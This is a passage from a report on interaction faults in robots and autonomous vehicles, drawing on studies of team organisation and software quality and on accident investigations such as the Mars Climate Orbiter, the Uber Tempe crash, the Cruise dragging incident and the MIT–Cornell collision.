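Some programs for robots with two driven wheels, for example, subtract the turning rate directly from the forward speed. Canelas and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, but the formula given earlier for a delivery robot avoids it by multiplying the turning rate by half the distance between the wheels. Leaving out that factor is the same as assuming the wheels are 2 metres apart, unless another part of the program corrects for it.

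Other deliberate mismatches are harmless until somebody adds a component. A robot on a flat floor does not need the height field in a position message, so a developer may use it for the robot's heading, which works as long as every component treats the field that way. If another team then adds a component that reads the field as a height, a robot that has made a quarter turn (1.57 radians) will appear to be 1.57 metres above the floor. Phys examines one file at a time, so it cannot follow messages between components, where a mismatch between teams would appear, as it did on NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter.

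### Packages that will not install or run

Sometimes the parts fail before they can exchange messages because a dependency is missing or wrong. A *dependency* is something that a package needs to build or run, such as a library. Fischer-Nielsen, Fu and colleagues, in *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs*, estimated that about 15% of ROS bug reports concern such problems. The estimate is rough because it relies on a search for words containing "depend". They found a similar share in the top 30 projects on GitHub, so robots do not seem to be unusual.

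Fischer-Nielsen and colleagues give the example of a driver for Universal Robots' arms that needed Boost, a common library. The driver's build script mentioned Boost, but the list of software needed to run the driver did not. Developers who already had Boost would notice nothing wrong, but the driver could crash for a user who didn't. The repair was easy for someone who knew the project, but they note that such problems are especially confusing for newcomers.

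Estefo, Simmonds and colleagues (2019), in *The Robot Operating System*, surveyed 119 ROS users, who volunteered and answered in 2017. According to Estefó Carrasco's thesis, 84 of the 113 who had tried to reuse somebody else's package (74%) reported failing at least once. That is a share of people, not of attempts, so someone who reused twenty packages successfully and gave up on one could be among the 84. The most common reason was that the package was written for an outdated version of ROS (71%), followed by poor documentation (56%) and a bug in the package (50%). About a third could not configure the package for their own robot.

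### Robots without public trackers

All of this evidence comes from open-source code and public forums, and even ROBUST covers few complete robots at work because most of its bugs come from drivers, controllers and libraries. If a report did not describe the robot's task and how it went wrong, Timperley and colleagues made an educated guess about the effect on the whole robot.

The project did obtain a small amount of private data. *188 bugs later* (2019), the slides from an early ROSCon presentation of the project, lists ten bugs from a system identified only as "Confidential". The 2024 paper uses three bugs with that label to illustrate mismatched protocols and badly handled communication failures. Private systems evidently have interaction faults too, but ten bugs are too few to show how common these faults are.

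Some faults could be rarer in a company's own robots than in public trackers, and others more common. A company that writes both sides of an interface can search all its code for a mismatched topic name, so it may release fewer such faults. But a large fleet spends many more hours on the street than a research robot in a laboratory, which gives rare timing faults more chances to occur. Canelas and colleagues acknowledge that industrial robots may have misconfigurations of their own that companies do not disclose.

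Public trackers also cannot show how often a robot fails. Nobody recorded the total hours of operation over which the 27 crashes that Chen and colleagues identified occurred, which could have been a thousand or ten million. A fleet operator could calculate its own rate by comparing its bug records with its operating logs, but others could check the result only if it published both.

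## Does the way teams are organised affect how the robot behaves?

A mismatched topic name is a software fault, but it also means nobody checked which name the other author was using. If such faults come from how people work together, a company might prevent some of them by reorganising its teams.

The best-known version of this idea is *Conway's law*. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure is "a copy of the organization's communication structure". The reasoning is that two components can work together only if somebody decides how they connect, which requires the people building them to communicate. Teams that talk every day can manage a complicated connection, while teams that rarely talk will keep it simple or each guess what the other is doing.

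A robot company with a perception team in one building and a planning team in another will probably end up with separate perception and planning programs that exchange a few kinds of message. If six people in one room did both jobs, they might write a single program.

Conway's law predicts the structure of a design, not whether a robot will behave badly. A robot whose software mirrors the organisation chart can work well if the chart divides the work sensibly. To show that team organisation affects behaviour, researchers also need evidence that some ways of organising people lead to more failures.

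Conway had little evidence for the idea at first. Harvard Business Review rejected his paper because, as he recalls, he had not proved his thesis, and the computing magazine Datamation published it instead. Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing software projects.

### Fifty people and 1,225 pairs

Brooks also counted the possible lines of communication in a team. As with pairs of features, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people have 45 possible links and 50 people have 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many links.

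No real team uses all of these links, and Brooks thought the purpose of organising people was to reduce the communication they need. Suppose a company divides its 50 engineers into five teams of ten, and one representative from each team meets the other four. There are 45 links inside each team, or 225 in all, and 10 between the representatives, so the total falls from 1,225 to 235.

The other 990 pairs of engineers now depend on the representatives and on written interfaces to exchange important information. In the scenario with the driverless car Alice, braking tilted the lidars, and the car could no longer detect the traffic. If one engineer knows how far the car tilts and another knows where the lidars need to point, but they are one of these 990 pairs, they may never discuss the problem.

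### Does software copy its makers?

Management researchers call the general form of Conway's law the *mirroring hypothesis*. They can test it by drawing two grids, each with a project's tasks as both rows and columns. A mark in the first grid shows that one task depends on another. A mark in the second shows that the people doing the two tasks have some tie, such as regular contact, a shared workplace or the same employer. The organisation mirrors the product if the marks fall in the same squares in both grids.

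*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of products including software, cars and bicycles. Sixty-eight of the studies examined whether the structure of the product matched the structure of the organisation that built it.

| Kind of organisation | Clear match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and industries (50 studies) | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
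| Open collaborative projects (18 studies) | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

Conway's law therefore describes a common pattern inside companies, but ten of the 18 studies of open projects did not find it. This matters for robots because ROS is an open project, even though separate working groups look after its main areas. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that contributors to open projects can coordinate without personal ties because they can see and build on one another's work directly. The number of studies is small, and Colfer and Baldwin labelled one of the ten as flawed.

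A match between the organisation and the design also doesn't show which came first. Conway thought the organisation shaped the design. But a company that decides to put a lidar on its robot will then hire lidar engineers and perhaps give them their own team, in which case the design has shaped the organisation. Colfer and Baldwin's hypothesis allows for influence in both directions.

The other 74 studies looked at how well organisations performed, and 64 of those were about companies. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 of the 64 and badly in 6. Unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in 10. These counts favour mirroring, but with too many exceptions to make it a rule.

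The ten unmirrored organisations that did badly made the same mistake, which Colfer and Baldwin call *premature modularization*. They divided the work as if the parts were independent, and later discovered that the parts affected each other. A robot company runs the same risk if it gives the kerb guard and the crowding guard to different teams before anyone notices that both need the motor.

In another 20 studies, companies kept engineers who understood more of the product than the company itself built, and the results were good in all 20. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers often choose successful firms to study, so other companies may have tried this and failed without being counted. Still, keeping such engineers is a plausible way to catch an interaction that isn't described in any interface, and Colfer and Baldwin found the practice especially common among system integrators.

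### Failures in Windows Vista

Much of the evidence linking how teams are organised to failures comes from Windows Vista, an operating system Microsoft developed in the 2000s. Vista is not a robot, but several thousand engineers wrote it, and Microsoft kept detailed records of who changed what.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied 3,404 *binaries*, the separate program files that made up Vista's more than 50 million lines of code. They wanted to know whether facts about the people behind a binary could predict its failures in the six months after release. They used eight measures, including:

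- how many engineers had edited the binary, and how many of those had since left
- how many times anyone had edited it
- how far down the hierarchy they could find one manager whose staff had made at least 75% of the edits
- how many parts of the company had each made more than 10% of the edits.

In the researchers' made-up example, 32 engineers edit a binary 250 times. One manager's staff make 190 of those edits, or 76%, so the binary has a clear owner low in the hierarchy. The researchers expected this kind of ownership to be good for quality.

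Nagappan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a random two thirds of the binaries, used it to predict which of the rest were failure-prone, and repeated this 50 times. They then compared the organisational measures with more traditional ones across all the binaries. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and *recall* is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

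| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Surprisingly, staff records and edit histories predicted failures better than the number of bugs already found. But the organisational and code measures partly overlap, because one of the eight organisational measures is the number of edits, which the model based on code changes also counted. The model based on earlier bugs used only one measure, while the organisational model used eight.

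The result also does not show that reorganising Microsoft would have prevented failures. A difficult job may cause a binary both to fail often and to need many engineers from several departments, and giving the binary one owner would not make that job easier. A manager can still use the prediction to decide where to test first.

On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that Windows Vista inherited from earlier versions, and only two of them had worked on the same binary in the previous release, Windows Server 2003. So even in a company that owned all its code, most of the people changing a component had not worked on its previous version.

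*Putting it All Together* used a related method to predict failures in Vista and in a second product, Eclipse, an open-source programming tool. The method combined a map of which components depend on which with a map of who contributed to them. Precision and recall reached 85%.

### More people or more distance?

Managers often expect teams that work far apart to produce worse software, because they have fewer chance meetings and shared working hours. Projects spread over several sites usually also have more people, so any extra failures could be caused by either the distance or the number of people.

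The effect of team size is easy to mistake for an effect of distance between engineers. Suppose, as an invented example, that every component with a small team has one failure and every component with a large team has six, wherever the engineers work. If 20% of single-site components have large teams, the single-site average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6, or 2 failures. If 30% of multi-site components have large teams, the multi-site average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6, or 2.5 failures, which is 25% higher even though distance has no effect. To find the effect of distance, a researcher has to compare components with teams of the same size.

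In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird and colleagues (2009) compared failures in Windows Vista binaries whose developers worked near each other with failures in those whose developers were spread out. Vista's developers worked in 59 buildings on three continents. The researchers assigned each binary to the smallest area, from a single building to the whole world, that accounted for at least 75% of its changes. In one model, binaries whose developers were spread out had 9.2% more failures than the rest, but the difference became negligible once the researchers allowed for the number of developers. Location alone explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in failures between binaries, and adding the number of developers raised this to 33%.

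Earlier research at the telecommunications company Lucent had a similar result for delay. Bird and colleagues report that changes to Lucent's software took 5 days on average when one site did the work and 12.7 days when several did. Herbsleb explains in *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* that multi-site work involved more people than comparable work at one site, and that the delay was associated with the number of people rather than with distance itself.

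Distance may still matter indirectly, by making teams larger. If a company splits a job between two cities, it may need extra people to coordinate the two halves, and a comparison between teams of equal size leaves that effect out. The Vista result is therefore good evidence that 20 developers around the world can do about as well as 20 in one place, but it does not show that spreading out a project has no drawbacks.

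Microsoft also did more to reduce the problems of distance than most robot builders can. Experienced engineers moved from its Redmond headquarters to its site in Hyderabad, India. All the sites used the same tools and worked to the same release date, and engineers in different countries often had the same manager. Bird and colleagues think these practices helped, but did not test this. They also note that Microsoft outsourced none of Vista, and that they have no reason to expect the same result for an outsourced project.

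That exception covers many robots. A team that downloads the navigation suite Nav2 does not share a manager or a release date with the people who wrote it. In such a robot, the distance that matters is between organisations, which the Vista comparison could not measure.

### Who needs to talk to whom

Brooks's formula treats all pairs of people alike, but most pairs on a large project have nothing to discuss. It would be more useful to measure the extent to which people whose work affects each other are in contact, which researchers call *socio-technical congruence*.

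Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, calculated it from companies' records. They began with a table, TA, of which developer had changed which file. A second table, TD, recorded how often each pair of files had changed together in the past, on the assumption that such files depend on each other. Multiplying the tables gives a third one, which shows which pairs of developers need to coordinate:

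CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

The last term is the first table with its rows and columns swapped. Congruence is the share of pairs in CR that actually have a link, such as being on the same team.

Suppose a robot has four engineers. The lidar and localisation engineers form one team, and the planning and brake engineers form another. The lidar engineer needs to coordinate with the localisation engineer, the localisation engineer with the planning engineer, and the planning engineer with the brake engineer. As with Alice, the brake engineer also needs to coordinate with the lidar engineer. Two of these four pairs are on the same team, so congruence is 0.5.

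The method can miss dependencies that the company has not yet discovered. In this example, if nobody had ever changed the brake code and the lidar code for the same task, TD would contain no link between them. The calculation would then omit that pair, and congruence would rise to 0.67 across the remaining three pairs.

Cataldo and Herbsleb applied the method to a data-storage system written by 114 developers and an embedded system for cars written by 380 developers in 37 teams across Europe and India. They then estimated the chance that a file would need changing to fix a defect. In the car project, these defects were found during integration and system testing, when interaction faults tend to show up.

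Higher congruence went with fewer defects in both systems. With other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance of a defect was 18.6% lower at the highest observed congruence than at the lowest in the storage system, and 7.6% lower in the car system. These are relative reductions, so a file with a 50% chance of a defect would drop to about 41% in the storage system and 46% in the car system.

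Those effects are modest. The arrangement of the code was much more strongly associated with defects. A file was less likely to have a defect if the files connected to it were also closely connected to each other, by 71.6% in the storage system and 90.4% in the car system across the observed range. Neither association proves a cause, but together they suggest that, for these two products, there was more reason to look at improving the code structure than the team structure.

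Working at the same location was associated with fewer defects in the car project but had no statistically significant effect in the storage project. The car developers relied on telephone calls and email because their company did not allow instant messaging. The storage developers had chat channels, and defects were less common when the people who needed to coordinate on a task had discussed it there. This fits the idea that good communication tools can partly replace a shared office, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to establish it.

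### Interfaces without an owner

Lack of ownership is a separate problem from size and distance. Two engineers at neighbouring desks may each assume the other is looking after the interface between their components. A team spread over three continents can avoid this by making one person responsible for the interface.

Microsoft's records suggest that component ownership matters. Wilson (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, describes a study of Windows Vista and Windows 7 in which failures were related to both the number of low-expertise developers on a component and the share of the work done by its main developer. Microsoft had a policy of strong ownership while developing Vista. On average, one engineer made 49% of the changes to a binary.

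But interfaces can lack an owner even when every component has one. In both of Cataldo and Herbsleb's projects, each component belonged to exactly one team, and defects were still more common where people on different teams needed to coordinate. The delivery robot's kerb guard and crowding guard each have an owner too, but nobody decides what the motor should do when the two guards conflict.

Teams can interpret an interface differently even when it is written down. Colfer and Baldwin describe how Chrysler hired a supplier to develop windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee and gave it explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, nobody made sure that both companies read them in the same way, and the design failed. On the second attempt, the companies' engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the wipers worked.

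Robot teams seem especially likely to have this kind of misunderstanding because their members have different training. When García and colleagues asked robot developers how their work differed from other software engineering, 24 brought up the mix of disciplines without being prompted. One described "dozens of integration points" that somebody has to design and test. When a mechanical engineer says a position is accurate, they may mean to within a millimetre, while a machine-learning engineer may mean accurate enough to avoid a pedestrian.

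In the same survey, 61% of respondents said that making components work together was a challenge. Of the thirteen who suggested a remedy, seven recommended following a clear architecture and documenting the components and interfaces. Yet the most common practice was to rely on the team's experience, so a team can lose its only expert on an interface when somebody leaves.

In *Survey on Robotic Systems Integration*, Hammoudeh Garcia and Wortmann (2023) found that 36.8% of their 118 respondents worked as system integrators, but only one had no other role. The most common combination of roles was writing software, designing the architecture and integrating the system. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard job description for integrators in robotics, and partly to their sample, which consisted mostly of software developers.

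This figure suggests that integration work competes with other duties. It does not show that robots lack someone responsible for interfaces, since a part-time integrator can still take on that role. There is also a lot of integration work, which accounts for about 45% of the final cost of professional service robots in factories and warehouses, according to industry figures cited in the same paper.

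The two surveys asked about the problem differently, which may be why they appear to disagree about how serious it is. Hammoudeh Garcia and Wortmann's respondents ranked a list of challenges against each other, putting adapting to a changing environment first and interoperability near the bottom. A problem that most people have can still rank low in such a list. García and colleagues asked about each challenge separately. The later survey also asked about interoperability between different *middlewares*, frameworks like ROS that carry messages between programs. Most respondents used only ROS, so they rarely had that problem. When the same people described the tools they wanted, 20 of the 78 who answered asked for help with managing common interfaces.

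University teams may leave more of this work undone. About 48% of respondents in industry said they completed every stage of integration, from analysing requirements to maintaining the system, compared with 13.6% of those in academia. The academics mostly skipped the first and last stages. That is understandable for a research prototype, but it causes trouble if another team later uses the code in a product.

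These surveys record what robot developers do and what they find difficult, but they do not compare the failures of robots built by differently organised teams. The studies that counted failures covered operating systems, a programming tool, a storage product and a car's embedded software, so most of the numbers on this subject come from outside robotics. Team size and unclear ownership probably cause trouble in robots too, since robot developers also have to agree on interfaces. The size of the effect is unknown. It could be larger in robots, because their components can also interfere with each other through a shared motor or a tilting chassis.

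A robot company could check whether the way its teams are organised affects how its robots behave by comparing its edit history and staff records with the faults found in its robots. Nagappan and colleagues estimated that an organisation with 30 engineers and three levels of management is large enough for their measures, so even a company as small as Serve Robotics might be large enough. To learn about interaction faults, the company would also have to record which interface each fault involved and who, if anyone, was responsible for that interface.

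## What have accident investigations found?

Companies rarely publish the records that would connect a robot's faults to particular interfaces and teams, but a serious accident can make some of them public. Investigators can then use logs, internal messages and interviews to trace a fault from an interface to its physical result. They have done this in detail for a spacecraft that flew too close to Mars, a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, and a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along the street.

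### Pounds, newtons and a Mars orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998 and lost on arrival at Mars the following September. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and ran it from Denver. JPL managed the mission and did the navigation.

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its solar array gradually made the wheels build up momentum, so it regularly fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated each firing's impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out the trajectory.

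NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies a mismatch of units between two programs as the root cause of the spacecraft's loss. The written interface specification required one program to report the push from thruster firings in newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-force seconds. The navigation software read the values as newton-seconds. Since one pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, it counted only about 22% of the push.

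The faulty component was the ground program, which did not meet its own specification. The navigation software correctly processed the numbers it received. As with Ingenuity's timestamps, a check on data types would not have caught the error.

The units mistake might have done little harm if the thrusters had not fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. They fired so often because the solar array stuck out on one side of the spacecraft. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect of this asymmetry by flipping the spacecraft over every day, but they later dropped the flip, and nobody told the navigators working on the flight.

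The orbiter ended up about 170 kilometres too low. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have put it only 12 to 17 kilometres too low. This estimate is rough because the effect of each firing also depended on its direction and timing. The navigators were aiming to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, and the orbiter could survive a pass as low as 80 kilometres, so with the expected number of firings it would probably have reached orbit even with the mistake still in the file.

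Reviews before launch missed the mistake because the ground program's developers did not use the specification properly when they wrote and tested the program. The board also found no sign of an end-to-end test, which would have followed the data from the thrusters to the navigators' results. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software.

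Several things hid the mistake after launch. For four months, formatting errors made the files unusable, and the navigators relied on emails to learn when the thrusters had fired. They started using the files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that the recorded pushes seemed too small. This was hard to confirm because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals motion only towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The spacecraft's computer was calculating the effect of the firings in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

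People inside the project therefore saw a symptom about five months before the loss, though NASA's account does not suggest that any of them had identified the cause. They discussed it by email but did not file the project's formal anomaly report for tracking problems. They were also short-staffed. The operations project was running three Mars missions at once, and a team lead and one navigator handled this one. According to SpaceNews's summary of the board's second report, NASA was then following a philosophy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper".

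In the orbiter's last week, the navigators' estimate of its closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival to as low as 110. The navigators discussed an extra course correction, but the team had not prepared for one. Calculations after the loss put the true figure at 57 kilometres.

Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancy, and two days later the units mistake was found. People search harder after a disaster, so the same conversation in April might have taken longer to produce an answer. Still, the two groups together had the necessary knowledge, and the organisational failing was that they did not combine it during the flight.

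### Ten readings of one pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed what the software had computed.

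| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
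| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | bicycle | still in the car's path; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software detected the woman in good time but never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but each time it changed her classification, it ignored those positions and treated her as a new object. When it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to make a new prediction, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

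This was an interaction fault between two parts of one company's software. The changing classifications and the prediction software's rule about ignoring the pedestrian's old positions would each have mattered less without the other. The prediction software also had a limitation of its own, which was that it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave her no alert. If a collision was still unavoidable when the second ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the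 car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Removing the wait would not by itself have allowed the car to stop in time. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, but had only 1.2. Uber later removed the wait, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on braking increase from 5 to 20.

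The Volvo already had an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent them. The second problem was much the same as the conflict between the delivery robot's kerb guard and crowding guard, where two safety features shared one actuator.

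Switching off one feature resolves such a conflict, but it is safe only if something else takes over the feature's job. Uber's software did not fully replace Volvo's system, which would brake to soften an unavoidable impact. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

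Uber resolved the conflict by moving its radars to a different frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances. Both systems were active when Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the driving time on public roads looking down towards it. Six seconds before impact, she looked down again and did not look up for five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react.

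The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed to it. It also cited research consistently showing that people are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures. Uber had originally put two people in each car, but removed the second about five months before the crash. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

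Uber knew about both of the main hazards in general terms. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. But it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for assessing how these hazards combined with the disabled brakes.

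### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her roughly 6 metres.

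Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent traced the car's second movement through several components.

1. The collision-detection software worked out where the car had been hit from the last tracked position of the object. Just before the impact, the car's own body blocked most of the lidars' view of the pedestrian, leaving only a raised leg visible. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
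2. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane had the wrong label in its map. The planning software therefore computed that the car still had to move.
4. The car pulled forward. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.
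5. One wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car.

If either the impact location or the map label had been right, the car would have stayed where it was and the dragging would not have happened. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, although the map data evidently contained a mistake. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) takes this finding as a reason to look for *functional insufficiencies*, cases where a system works as its designers intended but the design is inadequate for the situation. Finding them is a task for validation rather than verification.

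Pulling over is a reasonable response to many faults. Stationary Cruise cars had blocked traffic in San Francisco and drawn heavy criticism, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design, though he has no direct evidence. He argues that after hitting something that might be a person, the car should have waited for a human to check. Staff at a remote centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that Cruise could have kept safety drivers in the cars while developing the technology.

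Exponent and Koopman disagree over whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking by then to avoid her. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which the first collision happened 2.9 seconds before the second. A car that recognised the danger then would have had about two seconds to start braking. Koopman's view that the car could have stopped seems better supported.

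The software predicted the paths of the pedestrian and the other car and checked whether either would cross its own vehicle's path, but it did not consider whether the two might collide with each other. It therefore did not recognise the danger, even though their predicted paths were consistent with a collision.

Cruise also failed to pass information between its own teams. The contractors in Arizona could see and hear what had happened, and another contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Yet the incident team first classified the event as a minor collision, and no company-wide message mentioned the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours later. Koopman found no explanation for this gap and recommended scripted handovers between such teams. Later that day, Cruise staff met regulators but did not point out the dragging, and California suspended the company's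 driverless permits three weeks later. The communication failure did not cause the injury, but like the faults in the car, it arose where one group depended on another for information.

The published reports do not establish whether anyone at Cruise had recognised the hazard beforehand. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded the company's wider safety processes from their work, so their reports might not mention an earlier warning even if someone had given one.

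### Logs and recollections

A more recent investigation shows that the first explanation of a crash can be wrong. In June 2026, a Tesla travelling at more than 70 mph crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using the self-driving feature. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB concluded the next month that he had overridden the feature by pressing the accelerator hard. The crash involved the handover of control between a driver and software, but on this evidence it was not caused by a faulty interaction between the car's components.

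In Tempe, the operator said she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. Without such data, investigators could easily blame the wrong component or person.

However, the company under investigation usually holds most of the data. In Tempe, NTSB could check Uber's speed data against separate records from Volvo's modules. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and stated that it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, both contain much that is damaging to Cruise, and those parts are easier to trust.

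### One injury in five million miles

An accident report can establish in detail how a failure happened, but not how often to expect another. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. If such injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, one in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million, and knowing exactly how the car misjudged the impact does not narrow that range.

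Investigators also see only the cases in which a combination of faults led to harm. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Less than 24 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Someone would also have to study the uneventful trips to find out how dangerous that combination of software and supervision was.

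Which cause investigators name as the root cause depends partly on how they define the term. NASA's rules defined it as the first action or omission in the chain that a policy or a person could have controlled, which led the board to the units in the ground program. A few weeks earlier, SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* had quoted a NASA statement that "The problem here was not the error", but the failure of systems engineering and internal checks to detect it. Both accounts fit the same facts. A count of root causes across many reports, made to see whether components or organisations are more often to blame, will therefore partly reflect the investigators' definitions.

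Hindsight can make warnings look clearer than they were. Estimates of the Mars orbiter's altitude fell from 226 kilometres to about 160 and then 110, which looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that it passed at 57. But the navigators had three methods that gave different answers, months of experience with badly formatted files, and a latest estimate that was still above 80 kilometres, the lowest altitude the orbiter could survive. Judging how badly they erred would require knowing how many similar discrepancies on other missions had turned out to be harmless, which the board did not count. Uber has less of an excuse, because it was already training its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks before the crash.

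Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they made some of the changes, so the simulation is little evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

A repair may not eliminate the behaviour it was meant to fix. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), US regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether a software fix by the robotaxi company Waymo had worked, because reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued. The investigation covered nearly 2,900 robotaxis.

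## What happens when robots from separate projects meet?

Uber and Volvo could agree on which of their braking systems had priority because both systems were in the same car. Two robots that meet in a street or a warehouse may come from companies that have never been in contact. Even if each robot has a competent system integrator, there may be nobody responsible for how the two behave together.

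### Talos and Skynet

In November 2007, the US defence research agency DARPA ran 11 driverless cars among human-driven traffic on the streets of a former air force base in California. This was the Urban Challenge, the competition that Caltech's car Alice had entered. About four and a half hours into the race, Talos, a Land Rover from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collided at low speed with Skynet, a Chevrolet from Cornell University. The two teams compared their logs and published a joint explanation, *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues.

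Skynet reached the junction first. Its software worked out the edges of the lane by joining DARPA's GPS points with straight lines. In this sharp turn, concrete barriers took up much of the resulting lane, so a small error in measuring them could make the way ahead look blocked. The car braked several times. Its tracking software then misread sensor data as an obstacle that did not exist. The software deleted it after about two seconds, but the planner had already marked the lane as blocked, and Skynet reversed one car length. It started the turn again, found the path blocked again, and waited.

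Talos came up from behind. A bug in its map made the lane 3 metres too wide, so it drove around the car following Skynet instead of queueing. At the stop line, it detected no traffic coming from the left and entered the junction. Its software classed anything moving at 3 metres per second or slower as static, so it treated Skynet as a fixed obstacle. Talos planned a path between Skynet and the left edge of the lane, then began to turn right in front of Skynet.

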